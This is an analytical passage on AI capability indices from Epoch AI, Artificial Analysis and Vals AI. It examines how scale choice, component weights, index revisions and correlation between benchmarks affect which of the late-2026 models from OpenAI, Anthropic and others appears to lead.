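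Anthropic adapted Epoch's code for its own version of the index and added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*. Anthropic's scores have the same name as Epoch's public ones but are not directly comparable to them.

### Versions for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

A single index value does not show which kinds of task a model is especially good or bad at. For example, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. Epoch therefore publishes separate index values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

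Epoch AI explains its domain scores with the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. The model's mathematics results are what Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 160, but weaker results in other domains lower its overall score to 155. The model may still solve fewer mathematics problems than coding problems, because the mathematics tests may be much harder and the formula already adjusts for difficulty.

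A domain score can rest on little evidence, since Epoch requires only two benchmarks in the domain on which the model scores between 5% and 95%. The mathematics and software scores also reuse benchmarks from the general index, so a high mathematics score does not independently confirm a high general one. The cybersecurity version adds many benchmarks of its own, and a model can have a cybersecurity score without a general one. A software company can use these versions to narrow its list of candidates, but they are of little use to a law firm or an accountant.

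### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index v1 on October 27, 2026, the same day as version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Intelligence Index scores are hard to compare over time because the index's components change. As datamager noticed, the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, although the models had improved. It fell because the company had added harder tests. With version 5, the top score was 58.

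The Progress Index is meant to stay consistent through such changes. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as "an item response theory estimate of general capability" across the company's own evaluations. The description does not give the formula, the benchmarks used in the fit or the models that anchor the scale, so a buyer cannot check the Progress Index as closely as Epoch's index, whose code is public.

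It does have advantages over Epoch's index. The scores come from a single tester, which removes much of the variation between harnesses. The charts also show each model's highest-scoring effort variant, which appears to be a single setting that a customer can buy, whereas Epoch combines the best results from several settings.

Artificial Analysis uses the Progress Index to chart how the price per task has changed for models above various ability thresholds. This is probably the most practical use of the index. A company whose work already goes well with last year's model can check how cheap that level of ability has become, and may find that it doesn't need the leading model.

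datamager built a similar index from Artificial Analysis' data, with one important difference. Once a model has a score, it never changes, and new models and benchmarks have to fit around it. o1 stays at 1200, and the best model in August 2026 was at 1900. This makes old comparisons easy to reproduce, but it also preserves any early mistake. Epoch's refitting can correct such mistakes, at the price of scores that move.

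### Whether a point is a real unit

Epoch AI calls its scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. It does not claim that other useful quantities rise linearly with the score. When the index launched, five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research group that tests AI agents. The time horizon is how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. On that relationship, a 20-point gain means a time horizon about 16 times as long.

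Epoch also says that the slope of a trend on its scale means nothing by itself, but that a change in the slope shows progress speeding up or slowing down. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports such a change in April 2024, when the best score began rising 90% faster.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI ability has no unit like the degree Celsius, for which a rise of 10 degrees is the same amount of warming wherever it starts. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap between them comes from the S-curve that Epoch chose. IQ has the same problem, because its equal spacing comes from converting people's ranks into points on a bell curve.

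Benchmark results cannot show whether equal steps on the index are equal gains in ability. Suppose three models have index values of 140, 150 and 160, and each value C is replaced with 2^((C − 130) / 5). The new values are 4, 16 and 64. If the benchmark curves are redrawn to match, the predicted benchmark scores are exactly the same as before. But the second step, which was equal to the first on the old scale, is now four times as large, so progress that looked steady now looks accelerating.

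According to the essay, choosing another standard curve would change the details more than the overall shape, and the benchmarks are the bigger problem. People design new tests to separate the current models, and many tests since 2024 have focused on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. The essay estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so some of the apparent acceleration might come from a change in the tests.

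Epoch's best reply is that METR's time horizons also accelerated in 2024. The essay responds that METR, too, combined short, older tasks with longer ones that separate models more sharply, so both measures could be distorted in the same way. It describes its evidence as far from conclusive, which seems right. The formula can distinguish better models from steeper tests only if every benchmark follows the same kind of S-curve.

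The objection is convincing against the claim that all 10-point gains are equal. It matters much less for the ranking of models, or for the expected score on a particular benchmark, which is the same on any relabeled scale. But some calculations depend on the gaps between models as well as their order. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a similar estimate of ability to calculate that quality-adjusted AI prices were falling by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks suspected of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training, kept the ranking almost identical, with an agreement of 0.998, but changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year because it changed the spacing between models.

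Dividing price by index points is an unreliable way to compare value because the result depends on the scale Epoch chose. Suppose one model scores 150 and costs $10 per task, and another scores 165 and costs $12. The first costs 6.7 cents per point and the second 7.3 cents, so the first looks like better value. If Epoch had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same test results would give scores of 50 and 65. The first model would then cost 20 cents per point and the second about 18.5 cents, so the second would look like better value.

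## How weights and choice of index change the ranking

The gap between two models' scores depends on the publisher's scale. The models' order can also depend on the publisher, because each one chooses different tests and weights them differently. OpenAI's autumn 2026 releases are good cases to study because several publishers scored the same models within weeks of each other.

### GPT-6 Astra under three versions of one index

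OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The same day, Artificial Analysis gave the model 61 at maximum effort on version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index, the same score as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 66.

Despite the tie, individual results changed substantially in both directions. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy on the same factual questions rose by 4 points. The model also gained 6 points on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of hard academic questions that HLE-Diamond later replaced. But it lost about 80 Elo points on GDPval-AA, which covers work tasks from 44 occupations, and 2 or 3 percentage points each on tests of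 customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. It also gained about 80 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, but that test was not yet part of the index, so the gain did not affect the score of 61.

On September 4, LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article in the French IT press, reported that the evaluations by Artificial Analysis and Vals AI had found no major advance, a fair reading of a score of 61. But on the same day Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, which added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated science test. Version 4.3 followed days later. It used a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced the customer support test with AutomationBench-AA.

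| Index version | GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra's position |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (September 3) | 0 points | 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 4.2 (September 4) | 4 points | Behind Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 4.3 (days later) | 6 points | Tied for first with Claude Fable 5.1, at 53 |

The model hadn't changed, but a buyer who looked on September 3 would have seen an expensive replacement no better than the old model, and one who looked a week or two later would have seen a joint leader.

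The published component results explain most of the six-point lead in version 4.3:

| Component | Weight in v4.3 | Change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Effect in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | Hallucination rate from 92% to 51% | +2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 39.9% to 59.1% | +1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | About +85 Elo | +0.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | +6 points | +0.6 |
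| GDP.pdf | 10% | 28.2% to 33.2% | +0.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | +4 points | +0.4 |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | About −80 Elo | −0.4 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 10% | −2 to −3 points | −0.2 to −0.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 5% | −2 to −3 points | −0.1 |

These add up to about 5.3 points. Rounding and the two remaining components, CritPt and AutomationBench-AA, would account for the rest. The figures are approximate because the Elo rows assume that version 4.3 converted ratings with the same formula as version 5, and some of the changes come from runs made for version 4.1.1. Still, the hallucination rate clearly contributed the most, even though no component had a smaller weight. AA-Briefcase, which had the largest weight, contributed about a third as much.

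OpenAI featured five benchmarks at the top of its launch page. Artificial Analysis added two of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench, in version 4.3 and a third, Terminal-Bench-Science, in version 5. Artificial Analysis says it had been building version 5 for months and brought parts of it forward. It runs AutomationBench on a held-out test set with its own scoring rule, which limits what a developer can gain by preparing for the public version.

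### The same model on other indices

Epoch's index ranked GPT-6 Astra first, shortly after Artificial Analysis had rated it as tied with GPT-5.6 Sol. On Epoch's index, Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and Sol scored 162, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At Epoch's estimated pace of progress, Astra's four-point lead over Sol amounts to about three and a half months.

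Mathematics probably explains much of the disagreement. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, and Epoch's general index includes the mathematics benchmarks. None of the nine components in version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index was purely a mathematics test. On software, both publishers ranked Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, by 167 to 164 on Epoch's software index and by 70 to 67 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which scores models inside coding products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

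The mix of tests in an index can favor one developer for years. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude models did better on software benchmarks than their general scores predicted, and worse on mathematics. An index with more software tests will therefore tend to favor Claude models. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. Epoch has a tool that lets readers build their own version of its index from the benchmarks they care about.

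Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* gave a third result on October 6, 2026, listing GPT-6 Astra at 63.13%, behind Gemini 4 Argon at 68.90% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.04%. Three weeks later, on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 at high effort. Points on the two scales are not equivalent, but the order of these two models is reversed. The Vals Index covers finance, coding, legal and tax work, whereas half the weight of the Intelligence Index goes to science and general knowledge. An accounting firm choosing between the two models has good reason to give the Vals result more attention.

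### GPT-6.2: a better score with no gain in coding

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra on that index, which put it second to Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two new models, scored 57, 2 points more than GPT-6.1 Sol. On the Coding Agent Index, however, GPT-6.2 Astra did not improve on GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points less than GPT-6.1 Sol. All these results were at maximum effort.

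Sol's loss came mainly from a 14-point drop on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, a question-and-answer test where it was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts. That test has no weight in the Intelligence Index. The index's two coding components grade software changes and command-line tasks, so a model can do well on both and still give incomplete answers.

Astra's 5 points are easier to connect to its strengths. It led all models on Terminal-Bench-Science and was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 on CritPt, HLE-Diamond and the accuracy half of AA-Omniscience. Those four tests make up 45% of the index. The two indices also use different harnesses. Artificial Analysis ran the Coding Agent Index in Codex, the product many OpenAI customers would use, and runs the Intelligence Index's coding tests in simpler harnesses of its own choosing.

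GPT-6.1 Sol had gained 3 points on the Coding Agent Index in September, and the next release roughly canceled that gain seven weeks later. A team whose programmers often ask a model to explain unfamiliar code could have seen the 2-point gain on the general index, upgraded, and ended up worse off.

The choice of index mattered less at the top in November. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Vals Index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names those two models as the top pair on Epoch's index, in the same order as Artificial Analysis ranks them. When one model is ahead in most areas, different mixtures of tests will usually produce the same leader. The leader can still be weak in some areas, and Claude Fable 5.2 did badly on one of Vals' legal tests.

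### Six leaders for nine components

When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 on October 27, 2026, six different models led its nine components:

| Component | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1812 Elo |
| AutomationBench-AA | Gemini 4 Argon | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Muse Wonder Full | 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% |
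| Terminal-Bench-Science | GPT-6 Astra | 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | 72% |
| AA-Omniscience | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 (combined score) |
| HLE-Diamond | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest totals, 58 and 57. One or the other led on components worth 65% of the index. On each of the remaining components, including all three office tests, another model beat both. Kimi K3.1 Pro led on Terminal-Bench 4.0 despite a total of only 46.

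Any model that leads a component outright will lead the whole index if that component gets enough weight. Six models could therefore each rank first under some weighting of these nine tests. Most of those weightings would be unrealistic, since people need an assistant for more than command-line jobs, but the top two models are close enough that a reasonable change in weights can reverse their order.

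### How much weight it takes to change the leader

GPT-6 Astra was stronger than Claude Opus 5.5 in science. Using the published results and the weights within the category, 60% for Terminal-Bench-Science and 40% for CritPt, their science scores were:

Claude Opus 5.5: 0.6 × 59 + 0.4 × 61 = 59.8

GPT-6 Astra: 0.6 × 63 + 0.4 × 72 = 66.6

Science makes up a quarter of the index, so the totals of 58 and 57 imply an average for the other three categories:

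Claude Opus 5.5: (58 − 0.25 × 59.8) / 0.75 = 57.4

GPT-6 Astra: (57 − 0.25 × 66.6) / 0.75 = 53.8

GPT-6 Astra is 6.8 points ahead in science and 3.6 points behind in everything else. The two models tie when the weight of science is 3.6 / (3.6 + 6.8), or about 35%, and GPT-6 Astra leads when it is higher. For any two models and any category, the weight at which they tie is one model's lead outside the category divided by the sum of that lead and its deficit inside the category.

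The 35% is approximate because it combines GPT-6 Astra's CritPt score at high effort (72%) with its total at maximum effort (57). Its total at high effort is 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page. Artificial Analysis quoted the 72% as the model's leading result, so its CritPt score at maximum effort was presumably no higher. If that score was 69%, science would need a weight of 36% to reverse the order, and if it was 65%, the weight would need to be 40%.

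Rounding matters even more. Rounded totals of 58 and 57 could differ by almost nothing or by almost two points, so the ranking could reverse at a weight anywhere from just over 25% to about 42%. By November 17, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. With a two-point gap and the same science scores, the ranking reverses at 42%.

Leaving CritPt out of the comparison avoids mixing effort settings. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5.5 was 4 points ahead on FrontierCode and GPT-6 Astra was 4 points ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving one percentage point of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science therefore cuts Claude Opus 5.5's total lead by 0.08 points. Closing a one-point lead would mean moving 12.5 percentage points, which would leave FrontierCode with a weight of 2.5%. Only a buyer who does a lot of research computing and writes very little software would choose that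 weighting.

For a company that does no scientific research, giving science no weight increases Claude Opus 5.5's lead from 1 point to 3.6. This gives the company more reason to prefer Opus than the headline scores do, though Opus also cost $10.04 per index task, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra.

### When the weights make no difference

If one model is better than another on every component, it has the higher total under any weights. A buyer can then reject the weaker model without deciding how much each component matters.

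Changing the weights would probably not put GPT-6 Sol ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, which replaced it after a week. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) listed gains on office work, command-line jobs, academic questions, long documents and factual accuracy. The hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%, and the cost per task at maximum effort fell by 31%. The old model could rank higher under some weights only if the new one got worse on a test that the article did not mention.

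GPT-6 Astra had no such advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still the best model on the presentation half of AA-Briefcase. A firm that mainly wanted good-looking slides could reasonably have kept using the older model.

Cost can be treated in the same way, as another measure for comparing models. Artificial Analysis draws a "Pareto frontier," the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on version 4.3, but Fable cost $7.63 per task and Astra $3.26. On score and cost alone, there is no reason to choose Fable. Its better results on AA-Briefcase and SciCode are a reason, but the total score doesn't show them.

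Most buyers have a rough idea of their priorities. Suppose a firm thinks science should count for between 10% and 30%, with the other categories sharing the rest equally. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 2.6 points at 10% and by 0.5 points at 30%. The gap changes linearly with the weight, so Claude Opus 5.5 also leads everywhere in between, and the firm doesn't need to settle on an exact weight.

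### Why a weight of 15% may not mean 15% of the influence

The hallucination rate had a weight of 5% in version 4.3 and supplied about a third of GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Statisticians who study country rankings have known about this kind of mismatch for a long time. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, proposed a way to measure it. They take each variable in an index and ask how much of the variation in the final scores would disappear, on average, if that variable were held constant. They call this share the variable's main effect. In symbols, for a component *x* and an index *y*:

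main effect = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y)

Here E[y | x] is the average index score among everything with the same value of *x*, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread.

The simplest reason that weights and main effects differ is that scores vary more on some components than on others. For example, an index might have two unrelated components, each weighted at 50%, with standard deviations of 20 points and 5 points. The first component's main effect is 20² / (20² + 5²), or 94%, and the second's is 6%, so the second hardly affects the ranking despite its equal weight. To give the two equal influence, the publisher would have to weight them at 20% and 80%.

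On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. It trailed by 25 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science, 31 on HLE-Diamond and 16 on CritPt. These three components have 35% of the weight but account for about 8.5 points, or 70%, of the gap. Artificial Analysis reported that the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 behind on version 5. (Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as open-weight here, although its developer had not yet released the weights.) Much of the change came from tests on which open-weight models were already weak, so a buyer who read only the totals might wrongly conclude that these models had suddenly fallen behind.

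A publisher's choice of questions also affects spread. CritPt v2 has 70 physics questions, but Artificial Analysis uses only 40, having removed the 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. On those 40, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 11 percentage points, or about 4.4 questions. If both models also solved all 30 of the removed questions, the lead on the full set would be only 6.3 points. Removing them therefore made CritPt count for almost twice as much between these two models, while its weight stayed at 10%. There is a good argument for removing questions that don't help show which model is better, but the decision affected a close comparison, with index scores of 58 and 57.

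Correlation between tests is the other reason for the mismatch, and it is harder to correct. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.95, and a publisher gives all the weight to one of them. That test's main effect is 100%, but the other's is still about 90% (0.95 squared), because models that do well on one nearly always do well on the other. In an index made of just these two tests, no choice of weights could make one four times as influential as the other.

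Paruolo and colleagues examined five indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables. A variable's declared importance was often very different from its main effect on the index. Because the variables were correlated, often no set of nonnegative weights could give them their declared importance. *Weights and Importance in Composite Indicators*, a paper in the European Commission's research repository, uses the same measure to study the same problem.

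A test with no weight in an index can still have a large main effect if it is closely correlated with a weighted test. A high total is then good evidence about a model's performance on both. This makes the main effect more useful than the published weight to someone who sees only the total and wants to judge a model's abilities. The published weight is the right number for a developer, because improving a model on the unweighted test alone doesn't raise its total.

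### What social choice theory adds

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's rankings into one group ranking. The same mathematics applies when benchmarks take the place of voters. Suppose three tests rank three models as follows:

- Coding: A, B, C
- Documents: B, C, A
- Physics: C, A, B

Model A can beat B on two of three tests while B beats C on two and C beats A on two, so a majority vote across the tests produces no winner. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

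In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more models, no method that uses only rankings can satisfy four fairly modest conditions together. The method must work for any set of rankings. It must put A above B if every test does. Its order of A and B must depend only on how the tests rank those two models. And no single test may decide every result. Average rank violates the third condition, which is why adding GPT-6.1 Sol could break a tie between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

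Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a weighted average, because the average uses the size of the differences between models as well as their order. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility result still holds unless those differences can also be compared from one voter to another. For an AI index, that means someone has to decide how many points on a physics test equal one point on a document test. The publisher decides this when it sets the weights, the endpoints of the Elo scale and the difficulty of the questions. The right answer depends on what the user wants the model for, so no theorem can supply it.

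### The case for fixed, published weights

If publishers dropped the total and let readers set their own weights, each of the five developers whose models lead the six components could choose weights that put its own model first. A publisher that announces its weights before a model comes out prevents this and gives readers a common reference. Artificial Analysis publishes its weights and a log of changes, so anyone can see its decisions and object to them.

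The company also uses weights to make cheating harder. Tests with private questions or answers rose from 20% of the index in version 4.1 to 40% in version 4.2, 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5. A buyer who reweights the index toward public tests gives more credit to developers who may have trained on them.

In practice, the argument is weakest on stability. Artificial Analysis says it deliberately held back changes to keep the index stable through several major launches. It then changed the index the day after GPT-6 Astra came out, and again within days. It had reasons for each change, and the newer versions probably measure current models better. But the company chose the tests and weights for versions 4.2 and 4.3 when it already had results for the model that benefited. The main protection of fixed weights is that nobody knows the winner when they are set, and that protection did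 not apply that week. This does not prove favoritism, and Claude Fable 5.1 still led or shared the lead in both versions.

Buyers can get the same protection by writing down their own weights before they look at the scores.

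## How well one number predicts results on other tests

Choosing weights helps only a buyer whose work resembles some published test. For everyone else, an index is useful if models that do well on its tests also tend to do well on tests outside it. They usually do, but less consistently among the few leading models that most buyers choose between.

### How often two tests agree

Epoch AI measured how closely benchmarks agree on the order of models, using 15 benchmarks (its page also gives the number as 17), any two of which had at least five models in common. For each pair, it calculated the rank correlation between the shared models' results, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The median was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs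 in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones, so a benchmark typically predicts the order of models in another category nearly as well as in its own.

Buyers can convert a correlation into the chance of picking the better model. Suppose the scores on two tests follow bell curves with a correlation of *r*, and take two models at random. The model that wins on one test also wins on the other with a probability of

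1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Correlation | Chance that the same model wins on both tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

The formula comes from geometry. Picture the two tests as two directions on a map, with an angle between them whose cosine is *r*. The difference between two random models is an arrow that is equally likely to point anywhere. The tests disagree when the arrow points forward along one direction and backward along the other. For a correlation of 0.7 the angle is about 46 degrees, and the arrows that cause disagreement fill two opposite wedges of that size, or about a quarter of the circle. (Epoch's rank correlations differ slightly from the *r* in the formula, but not enough to matter here.)

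At the correlations Epoch typically finds, the higher-ranked of two randomly chosen models also scores higher on the other test about three times in four. The formula covers only which model does better, so both may still do badly.

An index should predict better than any one of its components, because averaging cancels out some of the quirks of each test. If every test has a correlation of 0.7 with every other, the average of nine tests has a correlation of about 0.82 with a tenth. This raises the chance that the higher-scoring of two models also scores higher on the tenth test from 75% to 80%. Adding more tests of the same kind then helps very little, because the correlation cannot exceed 0.84.

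In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used scores that Artificial Analysis published on July 6, 2026, for 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (models at particular effort settings). Zhu held back one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the average of the other 11. On the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, the average of the other 11 explained 77% of the variation between configurations. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88, or to picking the better of two configurations about 84% of the time.

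This is the best evidence for composite indices, but it probably overstates how well they predict a buyer's results. Two of the four work benchmarks come from the same family, so when Zhu held back one, the other was still in the average. Artificial Analysis also ran all 12 benchmarks in its own setup. The index has no test closely related to a buyer's contracts, and the buyer uses a different harness.

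Epoch's index had a higher median correlation with individual benchmarks, 0.90, but that figure is partly circular because the index is calculated from those benchmarks. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, so results on even an included benchmark can differ considerably from the index.

### One large dimension and a small one called "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis summarizes a table of correlations. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component. Then it finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible and has no correlation with the first, and so on. If the first component explains most of the variation, one number can stand in for most of the table.

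The share that the first component explains depends on how many tests there are. For *k* tests that all have the same correlation *r* with each other, it is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Zhu's 12 benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.79, so the formula gives a share of 81%, close to the actual 79.4%. Twelve unrelated tests would give about 8%, and four would give 25%. A share of 64% on four tests is therefore less impressive than it looks, while 50% on several dozen tests is more impressive than it looks.

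Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covered 39 benchmarks at the time. The first component explained about half of the variation in scores. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it is roughly an average across the benchmarks.

The next component had its largest positive weights on agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through office tasks or operates a computer, and its largest negative weights on visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch calls this component "Claudiness" and considers it borderline significant, but does not report the percentage of variance it explains. The remaining components looked like noise.

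Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), two researchers at Microsoft, have since found something similar in different data. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, they collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. Their first component was again general capability. The second had coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other, and four of the five models at the coding end were Claude models.

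In the paper's subsets where every model had taken every test, the first component explained 78% to 90% of the variation, and the first two together explained 91% to 98%. These subsets were small, though. One had 42 models but only four benchmarks, and another had 13 benchmarks but only six models. Six models can produce at most five components, so the first two were bound to explain a lot of the variation.

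Their prediction test is more convincing. They hid half of each model's known scores and estimated them from the rest of the table, with a median error of 4.6 points. In a separate comparison, predictions from two dimensions had the smallest errors, and adding more dimensions made them less accurate.

Epoch's essay offers two explanations for why one dimension dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch takes Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

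A strong general score may reflect one broad ability or developers' separate efforts on many skills, and the difference matters to a buyer with unusual tasks. If it reflects a broad ability, it should carry over to a task that no developer has thought about. If it reflects separate efforts, it predicts only the kinds of tasks that developers have tried to improve. The score is probably a reliable guide to how well a model summarizes reports, because so many customers want that, but it may not be for reading handwritten land deeds.

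### One ability, three or eight

Studies disagree on how many factors explain models' test results. In a review of earlier work, Zhu cites Ilić and Gignac, who found one general factor across 591 models and 12 tests. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models and 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Some of the disagreement comes from the statistical rule for deciding when a factor is real. Zhu found one factor using a rule fixed in advance, but another common rule gave four.

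The ADeLe Team, a group that builds ability profiles of AI models, points out that factor analysis can only find abilities on which the models in the sample differ. If every model can write fluent English, or none can plan a long project, that ability will not appear as a factor. An ability that the benchmarks don't measure will not appear either.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found one general factor in 156 models' scores on 10 standard benchmarks. They then gave 10 models adapted versions of psychological tests, including a game in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to open the same box needlessly. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it received the game as pictures and 0.99 when text accompanied the pictures. Scores on the standard benchmarks had shown little sign of this weakness.

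An unofficial extension of Epoch's index estimates four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It was designed to put people on the same scale as models. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and badly on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so a single number can't rank them correctly on both. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until assumptions were added, such as that a new release in a model family is probably better than the last.

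The general factor may reflect something simpler than intelligence. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed results from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, where bigger models did better at nearly everything, and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for model size.

The extra factors improve prediction only a little. Zhu's estimates explained 81% of the variation on the work benchmarks with three factors and 77% with the plain average, but the plain average did better with a different type of prediction method. A buyer who looks only at the total therefore loses some information, but less than the debate over the number of factors might suggest.

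### Why agreement is weaker among the leading models

Almost any test will rank Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, above GPT-2 XL, released in 2019. If a study includes many pairs this far apart, its correlations between tests will be high even if the tests rank current models differently. Epoch AI warns about this effect and notes that METR's time-horizon data include both models.

Zhu writes that "almost any competent capability measure would pass" such checks. The ability estimates in *The Price of Intelligence* had a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's index across 504 models. They also had a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models, so sorting models by date would have done nearly as well.

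Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. Height is a good predictor of who wins at basketball among people in general, but a poor one among professional players, who are nearly all tall. If a correlation is *r* in a broad group, and the spread of scores in a narrower group is only a fraction *u* of the original spread, the correlation in the narrower group is about

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

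If two tests have a correlation of 0.7, the chance that they rank a pair of models in the same order is 75%. Among models whose scores are half as spread out, the correlation falls to 0.44 and the chance of agreement to about 65%. With a quarter of the spread, the correlation is 0.24 and the chance is 58%. These figures assume that the relationship between the tests is otherwise the same.

The models on a buyer's shortlist can easily have similar scores. Epoch's scale spans more than 70 points, but in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within four points of one another.

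There is little direct evidence about leading models alone. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and compared successive periods on the four tests with enough data:

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
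| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall as a sign that models began to specialize when developers released reasoning models. This is plausible, but the last row has only four models, and he says the data cannot confirm it. The four tests were also old, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and short programs. By then, leading models were close to the maximum score on some of them, so the remaining differences between their scores may have been mostly noise.

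The eight models behind the 0.90 in the second row came out within about a year of each other, but they ranged from Llama 2 70B Chat to GPT-4, so their scores were far apart. The spread in ability is what matters, and release dates are only a rough guide to it.

Removing the overall trend over time had a smaller effect. When Krakauer did this for 19 models on five tests, the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71. Zhu made a similar adjustment to the July 2026 data, and the first factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was very large, ranging from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Zhu sensibly recommends comparing models from the same release window, but neither adjustment isolates the leading models, because weak and strong models come out in the same month.

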